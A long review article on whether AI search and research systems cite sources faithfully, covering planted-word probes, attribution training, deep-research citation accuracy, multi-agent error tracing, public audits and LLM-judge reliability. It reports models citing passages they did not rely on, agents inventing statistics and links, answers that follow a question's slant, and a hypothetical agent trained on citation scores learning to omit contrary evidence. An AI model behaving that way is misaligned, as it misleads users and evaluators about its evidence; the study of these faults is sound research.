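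A raw rate like this doesn't show how many of the citations the planted words caused, since the model might have cited the passage anyway. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control without the planted words and subtracted its rate:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

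The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with 7 billion parameters. It received five fixed passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

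On one set of questions, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets that use Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set that uses web pages. Without the planted words, the rate was necessarily zero, because the model always chose the most likely next word, so the same input gave the same answer, and the researchers had picked passages that this answer didn't cite for the claim.

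Most products don't give the same answer every time. When Selvam and Ghosh (2026) reran GPT-5.4 on identical inputs in *CITECHOICE*, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a particular source changed. An evaluator who ran the probe on such a system without a control could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the planted words.

The raw rate was misleading in one of Khan and Bhuyan's own variants. They planted words from one sentence of an answer in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited the passage anywhere. It did in 79% to 90% of cases. The rate without planting was 100%, because the researchers had selected only passages that were already cited, so the high raw rate came from the sampling rule and the attributable rate was negative. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied,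 the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%, though only one of the four sets had enough questions for a reliable figure.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but their probe doesn't quite support that. The model's original citation for Heath Ledger pointed to the right article, and the model may well have relied on it. The probe moved the citation, which shows that copied words can attract one. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful. The probe can also miss unfaithful citations. If a model answered entirely from memory and then chose a passage to cite by its meaning, planted words would have no effect.

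Some moved citations may not be mistakes. The model was prompted to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and haven't checked by hand how often it explains the result.

The citation format may partly explain the difference between 57% for Command R+ and 14% for Qwen. Command R+ could cite several passages for one claim, and in the Apollo Creed case it kept its original citations and added one to the altered text. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it had to drop the original source to cite the altered one.

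### Training a model to credit its sources

Developers often train search agents by rewarding them for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model, and found no clear improvement in the honesty of their citations. On the questions where the original model's rate was 14.0%, the agents' rates ranged from 12.8% to 14.7%. The only clear change on any set was for the worse, with one agent's rate rising from 2.9% to 5.9% on the web pages.

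This isn't surprising, because an agent got the full reward for a right answer whichever passage it cited. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. The result might also be different when the agents run their own searches, as they had learned to do, instead of answering from five passages that someone else had chosen.

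Training on the attribution itself works better. In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues had models end each answer with a line naming the supplied information they had relied on, or "none". The researchers then removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer it pointed to, but gave that answer at most once without it. They trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the models' own answers, after correcting only the last line to match these results.

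The score averages how often a model credits information that influenced its answer and how often it correctly leaves other information uncredited, so a model that always or never gives credit scores 0.5. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 on suggestions from users, and from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages that argue for a wrong answer. The training has to cover several kinds of source, because models trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting the other kinds.

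Without such training, nine of eleven frontier models credited a user's suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The researchers didn't test these larger models on retrieved documents.

### How a model decides to cite

If a few copied words can move a citation, models may be choosing citations partly by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it a one-sentence document that either contained the answer or was irrelevant. After answering, the model tended to write an opening bracket to start a citation if the document was relevant, and a full stop if it wasn't. They then copied internal activity from one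 run into the other, piece by piece, to see which pieces changed this choice.

Many parts of the model affected whether it cited the document. Early on, the model seemed to detect that the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and this had a strong effect. Its internal representation of the answer, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the process that determines whether a model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer. That would fit the Heath Ledger case, where the copied words included a name from the question's answer.

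They also adjusted the parts they had found. Strengthening some of them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening others by 40% removed nine of 13 unwarranted ones. This is good evidence that these parts control citing. But the adjustment doesn't make the citations more faithful, because a developer could use the same method to make a model cite its documents more without relying on them more.

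The experiment also favoured name matching, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects and the model could tell from the names alone whether to cite. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a better test. The researchers also didn't trace how the model arrives at its answer, so they can't say how far that process overlaps with how it chooses citations.

Layout can affect citations too, even in a much larger model. Selvam and Ghosh took real search transcripts from GPT-5.4 and found pairs of documents that supported the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and had the model write the answer again. The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer, while the total number of citations didn't rise. In one pair, both pages gave the same rule about passport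 validity, and the rewritten page got no citations as prose but three or four with headings and lists. The model may have relied more on the page when it was easier to read, which the study didn't measure. Even so, the number of citations is clearly a poor guide to how much useful information a source contains.

### More searching, less accurate citations

All of these probes use short answers. Deep research agents write long reports from many pages, and the pages they cite often don't even support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored the citations of 14 models on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts for only 39%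 to 77% of citations. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5.4 scored 48% even though 100.0% of its links worked.

They also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
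| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would probably not notice any decline. Onweller and colleagues report an average drop of 42 points, but the drop varied widely between models, with GPT-5.4 losing 62 points and Opus 4.6 losing 22.

The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it seems plausible, since a long input also weakened the effect of a risk disclosure on investment decisions. Some of the decline may come from the scoring. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the method applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, which could produce more false failures in longer reports. The language model that graded the citations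 also failed any fact it couldn't find on the page or wasn't sure about, so a failure doesn't always mean the source contradicts the sentence.

### Where a multi-agent system loses a citation

In many deep research systems, several agents handle the evidence before it reaches the report. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. A citation can go wrong at each step. In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published a way to find out where. They compare what each agent wrote with what that agent had received, and look for four kinds of mistake:

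- The agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- The agent relied on material that had no citation.
- The agent dropped the citation altogether.
- The agent kept some citations but not the ones that support the sentence.

The method traces a badly supported sentence in the final report back to the agent that introduced the error. It doesn't count a mistake against an agent that faithfully repeated it from another agent.

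Three open-source systems were tested on 20 questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator introduced 84.7%, 52.6% and 100% of the errors in their final reports, respectively. In AI-Q, the researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of the sentences sampled and the orchestrator in 31%. The orchestrator still introduced most of the errors in the final reports because much of what the researchers write is left out, while the orchestrator writes directly into the report.

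The systems also failed in different ways. MS-Agent sometimes cited the ID of an internal note, which is useless to a reader, instead of a web page. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, often made up precise statistics and cited real sources that didn't contain them.

Some errors are almost impossible to spot from the final report. In one AI-Q run, a searcher summarised articles about the US Space Force and added a commitment to share tracking data that none of the articles mentioned. The researcher and then the orchestrator repeated it with links to real articles. In another run, a researcher had figures on pension funds' investments from several documents but cited only an OECD report that didn't support them. The orchestrator correctly copied both the figures and the citation, so the researcher's error ended up in the final report.

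Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the pages the researchers had cited, instead of the researchers' notes. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall by about five points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, but the standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller. The extracts also raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The grading matched human judgements on only 76% of 50 sentences.

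The method examines sentences that an agent wrote, so it can't detect a contrary trial that a researcher read and left out of its notes. The extracts wouldn't include that trial either, because they come only from pages the notes cite.

### Sources that never get a citation

The original, one-sided falls answer has perfect citation precision and recall. Its citations would also be faithful if the model relied on all three trials it cited. The scores would still not reflect the contrary trial that the model opened and left out.

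Citation scores can rise when an answer leaves out contrary evidence. Suppose an answer has four sentences with one citation each. Three describe favourable trials, and their citations fully support them. The fourth describes a contrary trial, and its citation supports only part of the sentence. Precision and recall are both 75%, but deleting the fourth sentence raises both to 100%. A developer who trained an agent on these scores alone could teach it to avoid evidence that is hard to summarise.

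Sources that an answer doesn't cite may also have shaped it. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a small model ten passages and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The citations matched the benchmark's list of supporting documents. But when the researchers removed one passage at a time, the output changed noticeably for each of seven uncited passages and changed little for one of the cited ones. This is a single example, and the influence score mostly counts changed words, so some of the changes may be rewording. The method also sets its threshold so that about half the passages will normally count as influential.

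In Selvam and Ghosh's transcripts, GPT-5.4 retrieved a median of 12 documents per question and cited a median of six. Precision and recall cover only the documents it cited, so someone has to read the uncited ones to find out whether any of them counted against the answer.

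## Audits of deployed search assistants and studies of their users

The public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot usually show an answer and some links, but not everything the system retrieved before answering. People outside the company can still audit these products by asking questions as an ordinary user would, saving the answers and links, downloading the linked pages and checking the claims against them.

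An audit of a deployed search assistant tests the whole product, including the live search and the company's instructions to the model, which most laboratory experiments leave out. But auditors can't hold the pool of candidate documents constant, read the logs or swap one document for another.

### Collecting answers from outside

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran scripts in a web browser because the developer versions of the products didn't return all the text, citations and web addresses the study needed. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used a fresh browser for every search so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. Its program typed each query letter by letter, with random pauses, to avoid looking like a bot.

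Cited pages are hard to check afterwards because some won't open and others have changed. In the DeepTRACE audit, about 15% of the addresses returned an error, often because of a paywall or a missing page. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the cited pages did not support about half of the claims in the climate category, mostly because people had asked about the weather and the forecast had changed by the time the program downloaded the page. Google's answers may have been right when they appeared.

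### DeepTRACE

DeepTRACE, published in September 2025, builds on a study in which experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology tried AI search products and described what went wrong. They identified 16 common failures, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues developed eight measures for those they could compute from text. The measures therefore reflect what bothered users, and none checks whether an answer is correct.

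Most of the measures come from two matrices of ones and zeros, with a row for each statement in the answer and a column for each source the product lists. In the citation matrix, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the factual support matrix, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$, whether or not the statement cites it. A language model fills in the support matrix.

Suppose a product answers the falls question with a filler sentence and three statements, and lists four sources. Source D is a contrary trial.

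| Statement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme reduces falls. | Cited, supports | Cited, supports | – | – |
| It improves balance. | – | Cited | Supports | – |
| Most people keep exercising for a year. | Cited | – | – | – |

The eight measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | A debate answer lacks either pro or con statements | Yes |
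| Overconfident answer | It is one-sided and its tone scores 5 out of 5 for confidence | Depends on tone |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that address the question | 3 of 4 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 2 of 4 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 3 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that would cover every supported statement, as a share of those listed | 2 of 4 |
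| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2 of 4 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites | 2 of 3 |

In symbols, the last two are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} S_{ij}}$$

The support matrix has no entry for a source that contradicts a statement. Trial D, which contradicts the answer, therefore counts as an uncited source, just like C, which supports it.

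The researchers put 303 questions to nine product settings. The experts had contributed 135 of the questions, and the other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of contested issues. These were the results for the deep research modes on 27 August 2025:

| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Uncited sources |
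|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 0.0% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 32.6% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 14.5% |

Copilot gave one-sided answers to nearly all the debate questions but never in the most confident tone. Listing many sources didn't guarantee that they supported the answer. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer, but three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any of them.

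Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text, and the lower figure is the bottom of the often-quoted range of 40% to 80%. Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so an accuracy of 58% means three or four correct citations per answer. But only about seven statements per answer were relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, there was roughly one supported relevant statement for every six answers. Both figures could be right if nearly all the correct citations belonged to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, or if the averages leave out some answers. The language model's judgments of support also matched people's only moderately well.

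All of these products have changed since the audit in August 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it and published the results. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor basis for choosing a product now.

### When a one-sided answer is a fault

DeepTRACE rates a product as problematic once 40% of its answers to debate questions are one-sided, whatever the evidence on those questions. But a high rate of one-sided answers isn't necessarily bad, because the evidence on some questions points one way.

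The measure is more lenient than it sounds, though, because a single contrary statement is enough to pass. An answer could describe nineteen good trials, give one sentence to a weak contrary one, and count as two-sided. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements across all the questions, but more than half of its answers to debate questions left out one side entirely.

The wording of the questions matters more, because they were leading questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who asks for reasons against something has, in a way, asked for a one-sided answer. If the premise is false, a product that only refutes it gets the same mark as one that only accepts it.

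A better sign of trouble is an answer that changes sides when the question does. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show GPT-5's deep research answers to "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?", and each mostly supports the side in its question. According to the second answer, a ban is meant to reduce plastic waste, but the evidence suggests bottled water does less harm than people think. Lopsided evidence can't explain both answers, because it would favour only one side. An auditor could ask for, against and neutral versions of every question and count how often the conclusion follows the wording.

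### Newsrooms as auditors

Journalists have run several audits, partly because AI products rely on their work. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and URL, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

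The tools rarely declined when they couldn't answer accurately, and paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites, and a licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee correct citations. The models tested, which included Grok-2, are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The test also measured whether the tools could find a source, not how well they weighed it as evidence.

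The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found major accuracy problems in 20% of them. EBU reported that Gemini did worst, with significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC round published in February 2025. The graders knew their subject well, but they worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience.

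The EBU has looked for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no later round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, including the findings that 45% of answers had a significant problem and 31% had sourcing problems.

A newer audit comes closer to testing how chatbots handle contrary evidence. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) used 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, supplied fact-checks. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in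 fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, pointed out the mistake.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Chatbots left a story completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, and summaries did so more often. The standard for ordinary results was lenient, because one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood was enough to pass.

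An answer counted as a debunk only if it started with a direct and accurate reply, analysed the premise or the sources correctly somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. This rule excludes answers that mention contrary evidence but bury it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. It didn't add until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Most readers would probably come away believing the story.

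Google objected, fairly, that such questions are rare, but that addresses only how often users meet these falsehoods, not what happens when they do. Bing stopped generating summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft, and Google updated some of its answers. Rerunning the same questions now could therefore make the products look better even if they hadn't improved on any others.

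### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews on a much larger scale. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those worded as questions. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited, except social media pages.

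| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Looser support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it) |
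| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) |

The last three rows make up the 11%. Petrova (2026) brought this figure to a wider audience in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. The figure could be too high because the researchers couldn't collect text from sites such as YouTube and Reddit, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every unmentioned or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. The true rate is probably between the two. Google responded that overviews sometimes draw on several pages, but the researchers had already checked each claim against all the cited pages they could read.

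The credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to how well the claims were supported. On average, these sites were more credible than the rest of the first page of results but slightly less credible than its top three links. Health claims were supported most often, at 95%. More than half of the searches were about sport, so the overall support rate is weak evidence about contested questions.

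Checking individual claims can also miss that an answer is misleading as a whole. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that subtly made conspiracy theories seem legitimate.

### Whether people open the links

Errors like these would matter less if people checked the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and people may overstate how often they do this. Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised field experiment on Google. According to Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and left users no more satisfied. The experiment measured clicks on the results below the overview, so it doesn't show how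 often people open the overview's own citations.

Citations can raise trust even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the citations were chosen at random (summarised by tairc in *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*). Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may lower trust, but if participants chose whether to click, the more suspicious ones may have clicked more.

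The one-sided falls answer might have the opposite effect, because someone who opened its three accurate links would probably trust it more and get no hint of the missing trials. Checking links probably doesn't protect people from this kind of answer, but an experiment that compared random citations with accurate but one-sided ones would show whether it does.

*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on which news brands the answers cited. This trust is sensible if the cited brand supports the claim, but the Tow Center found tools that made up links.

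Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports on experiments in which people tended to adopt AI answers without much thought. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell substantially when it was wrong, and using the AI made them more confident. A product that is right nine times out of ten could therefore help people on average while making them worse at noticing when it is wrong.

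### Where audits match the laboratory, and where they don't

Audits and experiments give roughly similar results for short answers. When Cattan and colleagues gave models a fixed set of search results, those results supported over 90% of the models' factual sentences. Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims in AI Overviews, which work in a similar way. Both kinds of study find that citations in deep research reports are much less accurate. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, the cited pages supported the facts for 39% to 77% of citations. DeepTRACE found a similar range, although the questions and graders were different.

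Two studies seem to disagree about whether more searching helps. Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse as they allowed a model more tool calls. In DeepTRACE, GPT-5's deep research mode did far better than its ordinary web search. Citation accuracy was 79.1% compared with 31.4%, and 12.5% of statements were unsupported compared with 58.9%. The experiment by Onweller and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of searching more, because it changed only the limit on tool calls. The DeepTRACE audit shows which mode did better that month, but the two modes may also have differed in their instructions and ways of writing citations.

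The findings conflict more sharply on false documents. A single harmful page nearly halved GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions in Amirshahi and colleagues' experiment, but the chatbots NPR tested resisted most of the propaganda. This may be because the chatbots were newer and could keep searching, whereas GPT-5 had only the one page. Adding a helpful page also made a large difference in the experiment, and the chatbots may have been able to find such pages because NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories.

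That would make the NPR result too optimistic for a falsehood that nobody has debunked yet. A working paper by Morgan Wack, whom NPR interviewed, is consistent with this. It found more inaccurate answers where dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These sources may have misled Claude, or they may have been most of what was available on the harder stories.

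### Unread or ignored

Suppose an auditor knows about all eight contrary falls trials and sees that a product's answer cites none of them. Without a log, the auditor can't tell whether the product never read the trials or read them and ignored them.

A list of sources isn't enough to determine how a system used the pages it retrieved. YouChat left two-thirds of its listed sources uncited, but it may have read those pages in full or only found them in its search results. GPT-5's deep research mode left none uncited, but a product that lists only the pages it cites will always have 0% uncited, however many others it read and dropped.

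Google's search results aren't a reliable guide either. Nearly 30% of the sites that overviews cite don't appear on the first page of results, so overviews evidently choose their sources in a different way. If an overview leaves out a contrary trial that appears at the top of the page, an auditor can't conclude that it ignored the trial, because it may never have received it. The strongest case is a claim that one of the overview's cited pages contradicts, like the one about Artemis II, but even then the model may have received only part of the page.

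Different mistakes inside the system can also look the same from outside. In one run that Hirsch and colleagues traced, a researcher agent's note cited a 1992 Berkshire shareholder letter, and the orchestrator paraphrased the note but dropped the citation. An outside auditor would see an unsourced claim and couldn't tell whether the system had invented it.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user tells them to look at the evidence again. If a second request brings up the contrary trials, the auditor knows that the product can find them, but not whether it had already read them the first time. The answer may also have changed by chance, so the auditor would have to repeat both the original question and the follow-up several times. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the British fact-checking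 charity's AI benchmark, takes its title from this kind of inconsistency.

Only Google can supply the missing record, and Xu and colleagues want it to give independent researchers structured access to its data. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) goes beyond a log and proposes that deep research agents link every key claim to its evidence and show contradictions instead of smoothing them over. With such a record, an auditor could see that the system had opened a contrary trial and what it had noted about the trial. The auditor would still have to test whether the trial had affected the answer.

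## How far test scores support a judgement about a system

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. To decide from these scores whether a system handles evidence responsibly, an evaluator has to know how often the judge is wrong and whether its errors make scores too high or too low. Even accurate scores may cover only part of what the system did.

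### How well judges agree with people

Automated judges are popular because human checking is slow and expensive. The DeepTRACE audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 checks of whether a source supported a statement. People did 100 such checks by hand, and the judge's answers correlated with theirs at 0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For ratings of how confident an answer sounded, also on a sample of 100, the correlation was 0.72.

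A correlation doesn't show which way a judge errs. Yu and colleagues, who tested whether models give dangerous advice after reading conflicting documents, published more detail. They measured agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance. Two people reached 0.66 with each other. The judges did much worse:

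| Judge | Kappa with people | Answers rated dangerous | Safe answers rated dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.12 | 41% | 38% |
| 7 billion | 0.14 | 55% | 50% |
| 14 billion | 0.38 | 32% | 24% |

People rated 15% of the same answers dangerous. By these figures, the smallest judge caught only about 60% of the dangerous answers and flagged 38% of the safe ones. The judges' main mistake was flagging answers that discussed a risk but advised against taking it. This is a bad mistake in a test of evidence use, because an answer that properly reports contrary evidence often has to discuss a risk. The two smaller judges also ranked the models very differently from people, so their scores were a poor guide to which model was safer.

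Larger judge models usually do better, but experts also disagree with each other. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank reports from three research systems at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. The experts agreed with each other on 55% of comparisons, and the judge agreed with them on 51.6%. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 participants compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched individual participants 68% of the time, while they matched each other 58% of the time, which a judge can achieve by staying close to the majority view. However, the study used only ten pairs, and people may prefer a report for reasons unrelated to its evidence.

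Hwang and colleagues also found that judges were better at ranking whole systems than single reports. The correlation with experts was at least 0.40 for systems, compared with 0.25 for reports. Errors partly cancel out in an average, so an evaluator can trust a system's average score more than the grade for any one answer. But the comparison covered only six systems, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all lean in the same direction.

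How far a judge's scores can be trusted also depends on how researchers checked them. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores and its reasons, and called 97.5% of them reasonable. That test is much easier to pass than one where annotators grade the reports independently and researchers compare the results. Someone who has just read a plausible argument for a score of 7 may accept it, even if they would have given a 5 on their own.

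### When the reference labels are wrong

Researchers often test a judge against labels from an existing dataset, and those labels can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the roughly 150 cases in which ConflictScore, their measure of unacknowledged conflicts, disagreed with the labels. The label was wrong in 28 of them, sometimes because the answer had gone out of date. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves. One page said that cats may be able to read human emotions but concluded that there was no scientific evidence that they can. The dataset labelled the page as supporting the claim that cats understand emotions, while the model classified it as contradicting the claim. The remaining errors were six faulty inferences and five mix-ups between people or things.

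If the same share of label errors held for all the disagreements between the model and the labels, the model's error rate would fall from 6.5% to about 2.9%. But the researchers checked only disagreements. If a label was wrong and the model made the same mistake, the case counted as correct, so the true error rate could be higher than 2.9%. Estimating it would require checking a sample of the agreements too.

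### Planting known faults

Overall agreement doesn't show which faults a judge misses. Wang, He and colleagues tested this in *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) by planting faults. They had a language model edit one step or passage in a research agent's working record or final report to introduce a single fault, such as a wrong citation, a made-up finding or missing evidence. Two annotators checked that the edited version contained the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Each judge then scored both versions separately and passed if it gave the original a higher score.

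| What the judge graded | Pairs | Best judge | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

A tie counts as a miss, so these scores don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. A judge that marks a long report from 1 to 5 may easily give the same marks to two versions that differ in one passage. Still, a judge that gives the same score with and without a fault is no use for detecting that fault. One category of reasoning faults covers made-up evidence and relevant evidence that the agent collected but left out of its answer, as the falls agent left out the contrary trial it had opened. The best judge detected 38.0% of the faults in this category.

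Grading one step or passage at a time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 24.1% to 55.4% for reasoning and from 32.5% to 56.9% for reports. Grading the whole text worked better for some faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic, so an evaluator may need both methods. Judges did worse when they had to pick the original from among four to seven faulty versions. This matters to developers who generate several reports and let a judge choose which one the user sees.

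Every pair in this test contains a planted fault, so the results can't show how often judges wrongly flag sound work or how common these faults are in practice.

### How judge error changes a reported rate

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the answers that leave out contrary evidence but also wrongly flags 20% of sound answers. If it flags 30% of a system's answers, only about 14% of the system's answers actually leave out contrary evidence. Out of 1,000 answers, about 143 are faulty and 857 are sound. The judge flags 129 of the faulty answers and 171 of the sound ones, so more than half of its 300 flags are false alarms.

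The correction is simple if the judge's error rates are known:

$$t = \frac{r - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} \approx 0.14$$

Here $t$ is the true rate, $r$ the reported rate, $c$ the share of faults the judge catches and $f$ the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Uncorrected rates also understate the differences between systems. If one system leaves out contrary evidence in 5% of answers and another in 15%, this judge would report 23.5% and 30.5%. The second system's true rate is three times the first's, but its reported rate is only about 1.3 times as high.

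To learn $c$ and $f$, an evaluator needs people to label some answers. If people labelled 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, the 14% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, however many answers the judge graded. Most of that uncertainty comes from $f$, because most of the system's answers are sound. Lee and colleagues therefore use a small pilot sample to decide which kind of answer needs more labels.

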